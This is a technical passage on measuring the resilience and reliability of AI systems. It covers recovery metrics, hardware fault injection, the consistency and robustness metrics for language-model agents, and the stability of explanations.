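The table also gives the ratio of the area under the actual curve to the area under the curve expected without a disruption. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) lists this ratio as an overall measure of resilience. The best score is 1.

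| Window | Lost area, A | Lost area, B | Ratio, A | Ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 15 days | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 30 days | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 365 days | 1.5 | 36.5 | 0.995 | 0.89 |

System B looks better in any window shorter than 15 days, and A looks better in any longer one. A's ratio keeps rising after day ten even though nothing about A changes, so a supplier could improve the score by adding quiet days to the end of the window. The bank therefore needs a reason for the window it chooses. For example, if it replaces its detector every 30 days, losses after day 30 don't matter to it.

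The choice of recovery target can also change which system recovers faster. System B settles at 89% of its normal accuracy. With a target of 95%, A recovers in 8.5 days and B never does. With a target of 85%, A recovers in 5.5 days, while B has a recovery time of zero because it never falls below the target.

Both the lost area and the ratio compare each system with its own normal level, so they fail the trivial-system check, as the relative corruption error does. If the fraud rate stays the same, a detector that never flags anything loses no area and has a ratio of 1.

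*RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents a free tool that computes many of these measures from a record of performance over time. Its basic area metric divides the area under the curve by the length of the window, which gives average performance, so a classifier with a constant accuracy of 10% scores only 0.1. But average performance works poorly for the accuracy check, because over a year system A averages 0.896, close to its normal accuracy, and scores higher than a rival that stays at 0.89 all year. Koenig and colleagues add that a short, deep dip and a long, shallow one can have the same area, so the tool also reports how long performance stayed below a threshold.

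### What "twice as resilient" could mean

Ford and colleagues argue that all resilience metrics in the near term are likely to be ordinal, meaning they can rank systems but can't show that one is twice as resilient as another. Their main reason is that a metric reduces a whole curve to one number, so very different curves can get the same score. The curve also depends on the disruption. A machine may cope with a 15-degree temperature rise but fail completely in a flood. The system's use matters too. A drop in a generator's voltage only dims light bulbs, but it may switch off a computer.

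The argument doesn't apply to every measure taken separately. A recovery time of four hours is twice as long as one of two hours, and with steady traffic a lost area of 3.0 means twice as many extra mistakes as 1.5. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2026), in *Computing resilience measures in dynamical systems*, define several resilience measures as real numbers, including the characteristic return time *t*_R. In the simplest case, a system near a stable state closes its gap at a constant relative rate:

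gap(*t*) = *d* · e^(−*t*/*t*_R)

Here *d* is the initial drop, *t*_R is the return time, and the total lost area is *d* · *t*_R. For example, a drop of 0.3 with a return time of five days gives a loss of 1.5 accuracy-days. The formula only works for small disturbances. After a large one, a system may settle in a different state and never return, so Morr and colleagues also measure the smallest shock that can cause this.

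Ford and colleagues accept that recovery time is a proper quantity, but they object to combining such quantities into a single score for resilience. Even calling that score ordinal would be too strong, because an ordinal scale must rank any two systems or declare them tied. One performance curve is clearly better than another only if it is at least as high at every moment. The curves of systems A and B cross after 6.7 days, so ranking them requires deciding how to weigh early losses against late ones.

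Once somebody has decided what a mistake costs, a resilience score can do more than rank systems. For example, if a bank handles 10,000 payments a day and each extra mistake costs it 20 euros, 15,000 extra mistakes by system A over 30 days would cost 300,000 euros, and 30,000 by system B would cost 600,000. The disruption is then twice as expensive with B, but only for that bank, disruption and time window. The argument that scores can only rank systems is therefore convincing against a general resilience score, but not against a cost estimate for a known use.

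Averaging the harm over several disruptions requires knowing their probabilities, which attackers make hard to estimate. Ford and colleagues describe a site with ten vulnerable web servers, nine of which the owner repairs. Random faults would then do much less harm, but an attacker who found the remaining vulnerable server could still get in.

### Recovery measures in machine learning

In *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues reviewed how researchers had applied the idea of resilience to AI systems. They organised the subject by threats, ways of tolerating and adapting to them, and indicators of resilience. They also adopted four stages from a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences: preparing for a disturbance, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting to cope better next time.

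Most of the studies reviewed covered only part of resilience. Many used the term to mean robustness against one threat, such as adversarial examples or hardware faults. Two measured how well a system absorbed disturbances but not how quickly it recovered, while another, on data that drift over time, compared algorithms only by recovery rate. Neither measure is enough on its own, because system B absorbs the disruption better than system A, but only A recovers.

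Moskalenko and colleagues also describe trading resilience *R* against normal performance *J* by choosing the design with the highest value of η*J* + (1 − η)*R*, where η lies between 0 and 1. If one design has *J* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.70, and another has *J* = 0.90 and *R* = 0.85, the first scores higher only when η is above 0.75. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but the designer still has to choose η.

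*Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience* (Faddi, da Mata and colleagues, 2024) follows an image classifier through repeated attack and retraining. Faddi's earlier master's thesis, *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (2023), describes a similar experiment in more detail. One attack, the fast gradient sign method, shifts all the pixel values in a single step that increases the model's error, and the other, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. The classifier was trained to make fewer mistakes during these attacks. Faddi recorded the number of failures, memory use and the strength of the added noise.

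Faddi and colleagues then used two kinds of statistical model to describe the results. One kind, the software reliability growth model, fits a curve to the running total of failures found during testing. These models described the misclassifications more accurately when they included covariates, which are other recorded quantities that might explain the count. This makes sense because fewer failures may mean that the classifier has improved or only that the noise was weaker.

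A resilience model follows performance itself. *Predicting Resilience with Neural Networks* (2023) sets out the general form:

*P*(*i*) = *P*(*i* − 1) + Δ*P*(*i*)

*P*(*i*) is the performance in interval *i*, and the model predicts the change Δ*P*(*i*) from covariates. Of the resilience models Faddi and colleagues tried, a linear regression with interactions between covariates best tracked and predicted the classifier's decline and recovery. An interaction lets the effect of one covariate depend on another. For instance, noise might reduce accuracy by ten points when memory use is low but by only two when it is high.

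A close fit is a fairly weak test of such a model, because the next value is mostly predictable from the previous one. For system A, a forecast that tomorrow's accuracy will equal today's is wrong by only 0.03 on each day of the recovery. A useful model should beat that forecast, preferably several intervals ahead. A good fit also doesn't show that the classifier is resilient, since the same regression could accurately describe a classifier that never recovers.

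### Deciding what counts as a dip

Performance usually varies even without a disruption, so a tester has to decide which dips to count. Koenig and colleagues offer three automatic methods. One treats everything between two local peaks as a dip, another flags values below a threshold, and the third uses linear regression to separate steady periods from dips.

One study tested its tool on four systems that identify gases in a pipeline while the sensors degrade. The offline classifier never learned from new data, and its accuracy stayed below 80%. Another system retrained on the previous batch of data, and two adapted in a lifelong learning loop, one of them with an ensemble of models. These three stayed above 80% until near the end.

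The tool also measures antifragility, which means that a system handles each successive disruption better. When dips were defined by local peaks, the offline classifier had the highest antifragility and the original lifelong learning system had the lowest. When dips were found by regression, the offline classifier's score almost doubled and two other systems fell to zero. The original lifelong learning system had no score because the regression method found only one dip, so there was nothing to compare it with.

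The metric fails two of the five checks here. The choice of dip detector changed the scores greatly, and a classifier that was always below the accuracy threshold scored highest under both detectors. Koenig and colleagues call the result unexpected and conclude that a naive measure of antifragility may not be enough. Such results are possible because the metric depends on the change between dips, not on their level. A system whose lowest accuracy in three successive dips is 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 scores above 1 on this aspect, while a system with 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 scores 0.

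The tool's integrated metric can rise even when the lost area grows. It multiplies the lowest performance, the recovered share and the "rapidity", then divides the result by one plus the average loss during the dip. Rapidity is the slope of the recovery divided by the slope of the fall. If a detector's accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.6 in one day and recovers over ten days, its score is 0.05. If the drop also takes ten days, the score rises to 0.52, although the lost area grows from 1.65 to 3.0 accuracy-days. Koenig and colleagues warn that the product implicitly weights its parts, and that rapidity, unlike the other parts, has no upper limit.

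### Hardware faults

Disruptions can also start in the computer that runs the model. *Robust Computing for Machine Learning-Based Systems* illustrates how a high-energy particle can flip a stored bit, and how ageing or small manufacturing differences can make circuits unreliable. Moskalenko and colleagues add electromagnetic interference and unstable power supplies, which can corrupt a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or cause errors in its calculations.

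Testers study such faults by fault injection. They change a bit on purpose, run the program and compare the output with that of a fault-free run. A fault may have no effect, or it may crash the program or trigger a warning. If it does neither but changes the output, the result is silent data corruption:

silent data corruption rate = (injected faults that silently change the output) / (all injected faults)

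*FlipTracker* (2018), a study of scientific programs on large computers, uses "resilience" for the share of runs that still succeed after a fault. That number doesn't separate crashes from silent errors. Suppose two programs each succeed in 90% of runs, but one crashes in 9% and is silently wrong in 1%, while the other crashes in 1% and is silently wrong in 9%. The second is far more dangerous for a bank. The study also looked for code patterns that cancel faults, and truncation and conditional statements were among the strongest predictors of success. Truncation can discard the corrupted digits, and a comparison can give the same result despite a small error. A classifier's last step is a comparison that picks the class with the highest score, so small errors often leave its answer unchanged.

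The rate depends heavily on the fault model, which is the tester's assumption about what breaks. Many programs store a weight in 32 bits, eight of which form the exponent that sets its rough size. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into a number with 39 digits. In a hypothetical network whose weights all lie between −1 and 1, the top exponent bit is always 0, and the answer changes only when a fault alters that bit.

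| Assumed fault in one weight | Silent data corruption rate |
|---|---|
| Any one of the 32 bits flips | 3.1% |
| One of the eight exponent bits flips | 12.5% |
| The top exponent bit is stuck at 0 | 0% |
| The top exponent bit is stuck at 1 | 100% |

Every row of the table uses the same network. If the memory corrects single flipped bits, all the flips in the table become harmless, and the tester should study double flips or processor faults instead. The tester also decides what counts as a changed output. A change in the eighth decimal of a confidence score counts if the outputs must match exactly, but not if only the chosen class matters. Under the class-only rule, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a rate of zero, which is the best possible result.

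A low rate of silent data corruption per fault doesn't guarantee few errors per year, because a larger model has more bits that faults can hit. If one network has ten times as many bits as another and half its corruption rate per fault, it will have about five times as many silent errors on the same kind of hardware.

The rate measures robustness to hardware faults because it involves no recovery, although some studies call it "resilience". Recovery can be as simple as loading a clean copy of the weights, but somebody has to know it's necessary. Until then, a flipped bit in a stored weight can keep causing mistakes, and the system loses accuracy every day, as system B does.

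### Who does the recovering

People normally have to repair a fraud detector. Somebody notices the extra mistakes, collects new payments with correct labels, retrains the model and deploys the new version. Ford and colleagues argue that a resilience metric depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. In their example, a generator fails and batteries keep the power on until a person installs a new one. The system has recovered only if that person counts as part of it. If people always count, nearly every system is resilient in some sense, because people can rebuild almost anything.

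Suppose two banks each try two detectors and record how long recovery takes after the same disruption.

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 2 days | 3 days |
| Bank 2 | 20 days | 21 days |

Detector X recovers one day faster than detector Y at both banks, but both detectors recover 18 days faster at bank 1 than at bank 2. If a supplier compared detector Y at bank 1 with detector X at bank 2, Y would seem far more resilient, only because of the difference in staff. A fair comparison of models needs the same team, data and computers for both, whereas a regulator who wants to know how long customers will suffer should measure the whole organisation's recovery time. Reporting the times for detection, labelling, retraining and release separately also helps. The number of newly labelled cases needed to regain a given accuracy reflects the model more closely than recovery time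 does, because it doesn't depend on how fast people work.

Moskalenko and colleagues start from the more optimistic hypothesis that AI systems can be naturally resilient if engineers choose suitable architectures and training. The lifelong learning systems in the gas study partly fit this hypothesis, since they kept adapting as the sensors degraded.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested agents that relieve overloaded power lines on their own in a simulated grid. The agents are programs that learn by trial and reward, not language models. The tests disturbed the information the agents received without changing the actual state of the grid, so a drop in performance came from the agents' responses and not from a damaged line.

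Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, trained agents to defend a computer network and found that strengthening the network in advance and promptly restoring compromised machines were critical. Because the study measures the network's recovery, a good score shows that the agent helps a network recover, but not that the agent itself would recover from a disruption.

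Neither study timed the recovery of a deployed model. Faddi and colleagues ran their attacks and retraining as an experiment, and Koenig and colleagues reused accuracy curves from earlier research. Published evidence on recovery in everyday use therefore seems scarce, and none of these metrics has passed the field check. Tests of language-model agents include broken tools, and incident reports give some recovery times from real use. But to compare two products, a buyer would need recovery times for the same kind of disruption, with the same people making the repairs.

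## Consistency and fault tolerance of AI agents

Even without any disruption, a language-model agent may complete a task in the morning and fail at it in the afternoon, with the same model, tools and request. Suppose a bank lets an agent cancel stolen cards, and the agent succeeds nine times out of ten. If it always fails on the same kind of request, such as those for joint accounts, the bank can send those requests to staff. The bank can't do this if the failures are random, even though accuracy is still 90%, because it doesn't know in advance which requests will fail.

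In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to measure reliability with twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took the groups from practices that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They meant the metrics to be independent of accuracy, so that a dependable agent could score well even if its accuracy was modest.

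### The experiments and the twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web searches, files or short programs, and an answer counts only if it matches the stored answer exactly, apart from some differences in formatting. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the right state. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

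Every agent attempted every task five times. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and the researchers set it to zero wherever the provider allowed. Repeated runs still differ, because rounding and the load on the provider's servers can change a word, and one changed word can lead the agent to act differently. Products may need a higher temperature to work well, so the study may overestimate their consistency.

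In further runs, tool calls failed with a nominal probability of 0.2, data arrived in unfamiliar formats, or the agent received one of five GPT-4o rewordings of the instructions. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

The table lists the metrics and the τ-bench scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, taken from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* page. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

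| Group | Metric | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Weight in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.829 | 1/9 |
| | Action mix | Whether successful runs use the same kinds of action | 0.883 | 1/18 |
| | Action order | Whether successful runs take the steps in the same order | 0.815 | 1/18 |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary | 0.840 | 1/9 |
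| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with failing tools, relative to normal | 1.000 | 1/9 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, relative to normal | 0.919 | 1/9 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal | 1.000 | 1/9 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus ECE | 0.890 | 0 |
| | Discrimination | AUROC | 0.720 | 0 |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score | 0.844 | 1/3 |
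| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.936 | 0 |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations | 0.400 | 0 |

According to Princeton University's *Methodology* page, the weights come from averaging in stages. Consistency, predictability and robustness each make up a third of the total. Within consistency, outcomes, action paths and resources count equally. The Brier score alone represents predictability, because it already combines calibration and discrimination. It therefore counts three times as much as outcome consistency, which is probably what most buyers mean when they ask for a reliable agent.

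Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare but severe failures. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. The worst violation in a task counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high.

That product is an average, so it can hide severe failures too. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, which gives it a safety score of 0.96. An agent would get the same score with low-severity violations in 15% of tasks or high-severity violations in 4%. A buyer should look at the violation rate and average severity separately, and preferably at the violations themselves.

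### What the study found

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled faults and format changes almost perfectly, but their sensitivity to rewording varied a lot.

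Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that they estimate more accurately how often they succeed. Discrimination, the ability to identify which tasks they will get wrong, generally improved on τ-bench but not on the open-ended tasks in GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models over 18 months and came to the same conclusion. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, now also includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four clearly improved in accuracy, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The dashboard has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models.

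GPT-5.5's measured reliability depends on the benchmark. On Princeton University's *Agent* page, its overall reliability is 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. The difference is mostly due to consistency, which falls from 0.84 on τ-bench to 0.61 on GAIA.

Reliability gains look small partly because of how reliability is scored. On the dashboard's leaderboard, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and no agent scores below 0.84 on it, so that third had little room to rise. Comparing the slopes of the accuracy and reliability curves can therefore exaggerate how far reliability lags.

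The overall reliability score also does rather poorly on the accuracy check, since its rank correlation with accuracy across the 15 agents is 0.88. Part of this correlation comes from the Brier score used to measure predictability. An agent that always states 90% confidence gets a predictability score of 0.83 if it solves 80% of its tasks, but only 0.35 if it solves 20%.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

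Rabanser and colleagues expect some readers to object that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching, and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways. Two agents on Princeton University's leaderboard support them:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall rank |
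|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 7 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 13 |

The first agent has the lowest outcome consistency of all 15. A buyer would not learn this from its accuracy or from its overall rank, in which its high robustness makes up for the low consistency. Ranking the two agents by consistency alone would reverse their order.

Another possible objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight the dimensions or leave some out. That is sensible, but it also means the published total suits only users who share its weights.

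Reliability engineers might object to using the word "reliability" for agent benchmark results. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't give the probability that an agent will run for a stated period without failure. They argue that there is not yet agreement on what counts as a failure for an agent or which tasks it will face, and that measurement and formal theory should develop in parallel. The two groups disagree mainly about the name, since neither claims that a benchmark score can predict how many failures a bank will see in a month.

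### Outcome consistency

Let *p̂*ₜ be the share of runs that succeed on task *t*. An agent's outcome consistency on *T* tasks is

*C* = Σₜ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)² / *T*

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs have the same result, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

The first version of the paper had a faulty formula, 1 − *s*²/(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)), where *s*² is the sample variance of the results over *K* runs, calculated with *K* − 1 in the denominator. On any task with mixed results, the fraction is *K*/(*K* − 1), or 1.25 for five runs, so the score was negative and the software replaced it with 0. The metric therefore equaled the share of tasks with unanimous results. Four readers independently noticed the mistake.

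Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page lists an outcome consistency of 0.538 on τ-bench, calculated with the old formula, which means that 14 of the 26 tasks had the same result in every run. Under the corrected formula, each of the other 12 tasks would score between 0.04 and 0.36 instead of zero, raising the overall score to between 0.56 and 0.70. The old formula also depended heavily on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task gets the same result in every run on 59% of tasks with five runs, but on only 35% with ten.

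The corrected formula still depends on the number of runs, though less so. If the true chance of success is *p*, the observed share *p̂* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, and the expected score is

(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

An agent that flips a coin should score 0, but on average it scores 0.2 with five runs and 0.1 with ten, because a few runs can agree by luck. A tester can remove this excess by replacing the score *C* with (*KC* − 1)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs.

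The adjusted value is easier to interpret because it equals twice the share of pairs of runs with the same result, minus 1. GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 on τ-bench becomes 0.786, so two of its runs on the same task had the same result about 89% of the time. All agents in the study had five runs, so the adjustment doesn't change their ranking, but it matters for comparisons with a study that used ten runs.

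Outcome consistency fails the trivial-system check because an agent that fails every task every time scores 1. Frequent failure also raises the scores of real agents. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard solves 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth best of the 15, while GPT-5.5 has 0.71. Rabanser and colleagues see the same effect on GAIA, where some models are more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they reliably fail them. The effect may also help explain why smaller models look as consistent as larger ones.

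A fault in the tester's software can raise the score in the same way. The Princeton team found that its agents had failed every GAIA task that involved a spreadsheet because of a missing import. Those tasks would all have counted as perfectly consistent. An agent that looks up the same stored answer in every run is also perfectly consistent, and the team closed three routes to the answers, including copies of the benchmark on public websites.

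Predictable failure has some value because the bank can route the affected requests elsewhere. But the bank has to know in advance which requests will fail, and it can't determine that from outcome consistency alone.

### The chance that every run succeeds

Yao and colleagues introduced the metric pass^k along with τ-bench in 2024. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of a task, averaged over tasks. It is stricter than the older metric pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each run has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. At the time, even the best agents solved fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 was below 25%.

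If *c* of *n* runs succeed, a tester can estimate pass^k as the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6.

The next table compares the metrics for five made-up agents. Outcome consistency is the expected score with five runs.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
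|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Solves every task with probability 0.6 | 60% | 0.23 | 8% |
| Solves every task with probability 0.9 | 90% | 0.71 | 59% |
| Flips a coin on every task | 50% | 0.20 | 3% |
| Always fails | 0% | 1 | 0% |

pass^k puts the useless agent last, where it belongs. However, it mixes accuracy with consistency, so it gives nearly the same score to the limited but steady agent in the first row and the capable but erratic one in the third. The choice of *k* decides which of them ranks higher. The erratic agent leads by 90% to 60% at *k* = 1, but trails by 35% to 60% at *k* = 10.

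*k* has a natural interpretation, unlike the perturbation budgets for image classifiers. If a customer's payroll depends on an agent completing the same transfer correctly 12 times a year, the bank should look at pass^12. Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting success in all of *k* attempts. Buyers still need accuracy as well as pass^k, because the first and third agents need different repairs at a pass^k of 60%.

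### Action paths and resources

An agent can reach the right result in different ways. The action-order metric counts the edits needed to turn one run's list of steps into another's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose one run checks the booking, then the fare rules, then issues a refund, while another checks the fare rules before the booking. Both use the same three actions, so the action-mix score is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two edits, so the action-order score is 0.33.

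Rabanser and colleagues find that agents score substantially higher on action mix than on action order, and conclude that agents are more consistent in which actions they take than in when they take them. Part of this gap comes from how the metrics are defined, since two runs with the same steps in the same order always have the same mix, but two runs with the same mix can differ in order. The action-mix score also depends on the formula used. The paper's formula uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, whereas Princeton University's methodology page uses its square root. A divergence of 0.04 gives an action-mix score of 0.96 with the paper's formula and 0.80 with the other.

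These two metrics compare only successful runs. Tasks with fewer than two successes are excluded because they have no pair to compare, so weak agents are in effect scored on an easier set of tasks.

The resource metric is calculated by dividing the standard deviation of each quantity, such as cost, running time or number of calls, by its mean. These ratios are averaged to get *v*, and the score is e^(−*v*). If the standard deviations average 20% of the means, the score is 0.82. Running time depends on how busy the provider's servers are, so the same agent may score higher at night.

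### Injected faults

Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without failing tools:

*R*_fault = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1)

Twelve of the 15 agents on the leaderboard score at least 0.95 for fault tolerance, and the least accurate agent scores 1.00. These high scores might mean that the agents handle faults well or that the test exposes them to few faults.

The paper's pseudocode supports the second explanation. A call triggers a fault with probability 0.2. The testing software, not the agent, then retries up to three times, with chances of success of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

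0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the software works as described, only about 2% of calls return a fault. An agent that makes ten calls would encounter a fault in 19% of its runs, compared with 89% if every triggered fault reached it. Testing with so few faults would overestimate the agent's fault tolerance, just as testing with weak attacks overestimates the robustness of image classifiers.

Most of the injected faults are also easy to recognise. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and broken connections make up 90% of them, and all come with an explicit error. The other 10% return truncated, malformed or empty data. None of the seven types returns plausible but wrong data, like the out-of-date procedure in the maintenance example from Pan and colleagues. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes represent only part of what agents meet in practice. The high scores are therefore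 good evidence that agents tolerate an occasional error message, but little evidence of how they handle worse faults.

Capping the ratio at 1 can make agents, especially weak ones, look fragile even when faults don't affect them. Such an agent will by chance do slightly better with faults in some experiments and slightly worse in others. The cap removes the gains but not the losses, so the average score falls below 1. If the agent solves each of 26 tasks with probability 0.8, its expected score is about 0.95 with one run per task in each condition and 0.98 with five. If the probability is 0.2, the expected score is only about 0.9 even with five runs, because the same chance variation is larger relative to the agent's accuracy.

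Reporting the uncapped ratio with its margin of error would avoid this. The same cap applies to environment and prompt robustness, so it affects all three robustness metrics.

### Sensitivity to wording

Prompt robustness has the same form:

*R*_prompt = min(accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy, 1)

Prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 on the leaderboard, and Rabanser and colleagues regard it as the robustness metric that best separates the agents. Some of the differences may be noise. GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting scores 0.894 on τ-bench, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 67.7% to about 60.5%. With 26 tasks and five runs per condition, the standard error of that drop could be as large as six percentage points.

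Researchers disagree about how much of language models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the models themselves. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes in formatting alone could cause large swings in accuracy. Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring of the answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly under each of two prompts, but replies with single letters under the first and writes 30 of its correct answers as full sentences under the second. A program that accepts only single letters would report a fall from 80% to 50%, while a person marking the answers would see no change.

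Sclar and colleagues changed the layout of the prompt, whereas Hua and colleagues studied how the scoring method affects the result. Rabanser and colleagues kept the scoring the same and rewrote whole instructions in a casual style, with typos and abbreviations, for agents that take many steps. The differences they found between models therefore don't refute the argument about scoring.

The two benchmarks used by Rabanser and colleagues score answers differently, which allows a partial comparison. On τ-bench, which scores only the final state of the database, most leading models lost little accuracy when the instructions changed. On GAIA, where the answer must match the stored text, several models lost a lot. One would expect this difference if rigid scoring caused part of the loss. Rabanser and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that GAIA allows many routes to an answer, so a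 small misreading can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing. Re-marking the existing GAIA answers with a lenient judge could help decide between the two explanations, since the scoring would be the cause if the losses nearly disappeared.

A wrongly formatted answer may be a real failure for some users. If a bank's payment software accepts only a number, an agent that returns a sentence has failed, even if the sentence is correct.

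The rewordings can also change how hard a task is. For example, one sample question in the paper is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names Paris directly, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. The only filter the paper describes for unsuitable rewordings removes those shorter than ten characters. Some format changes for the environment metric also alter the wording of GAIA questions, so the two metrics partly measure the same thing.

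### The effect of flawed tasks

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' scores on all 50 tasks with their scores on the 26 sound ones. Without the flawed tasks, accuracy rose significantly. Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. Consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably.

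Wrong answer keys could produce this pattern, as a hypothetical agent illustrates. The agent succeeds on any task with probability 0.9 and always states a confidence of 90%. On the 24 flawed tasks, every run counts as a failure because the answer key is wrong. Rewording the instructions reduces the agent's number of successes by a tenth.

| Metric | 26 sound tasks | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 47% |
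| Calibration score | 1 | 0.57 |
| Outcome consistency, five runs | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The agent is perfectly calibrated, but the wrong answer keys make it look badly overconfident. They also raise its outcome consistency, because it fails the flawed tasks every time. They don't change its prompt robustness, because they lower accuracy by the same proportion with and without rewording. Ambiguous tasks would instead lower consistency, since an agent may interpret them differently from one run to the next. The 24 tasks included both kinds of error, so it isn't surprising that the effect on consistency varied from agent to agent.

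The comparison doesn't completely isolate the errors, because removing nearly half the tasks may also change the average difficulty of the set. The smaller set also makes every score less certain. Five runs of 26 tasks give 130 confidence ratings per agent, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. GPT-5.5's calibration error on the 26 tasks is 11%, barely above the 10% limit that Roelofs and colleagues found for samples of under 500 cases. A gap of a few hundredths between two agents' calibration scores on τ-bench is therefore too small to show which is better calibrated.

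## Stability of explanations

A fraud detector can produce different explanations for identical verdicts. This matters to a bank that has to explain blocked payments to its customers. For example, the main reason given for blocking one payment might be the amount, while the main reason given for blocking a nearly identical one is the merchant's country. A customer who sees both explanations will probably trust neither, although both may be correct.

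Explanation software often produces feature attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its actual and baseline values.

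LIME runs the model on random variations of the input and fits a linear model to the results, using the linear model's coefficients as the attributions. SHAP adds the features to a baseline one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. With many features there are too many orders to try, so programs such as KernelSHAP estimate the average from a sample.

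### Across runs, inputs and retrained models

Explanations can vary between runs on the same input, between similar inputs, and between models retrained on the same data.

Variation between runs comes from random sampling, so it affects LIME and KernelSHAP but not the plain gradient. Larger samples reduce it. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random generator, removes it, but the program then repeats the same sampling error every time. Getting identical results with a fixed seed is therefore not evidence that an explanation is good.

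Most metrics compare similar inputs, though researchers disagree about what that involves. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one definition based on how similar the explanations are for similar cases, and another based on whether the explanation stays nearly the same when unimportant features vary slightly. To apply the second, a tester must already know which features are unimportant, but the explanation is supposed to provide that information.

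Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate. If *e*(*x*) is the list of attributions for input *x*, and ‖·‖ is straight-line length, then

*L*(*x*) = max ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

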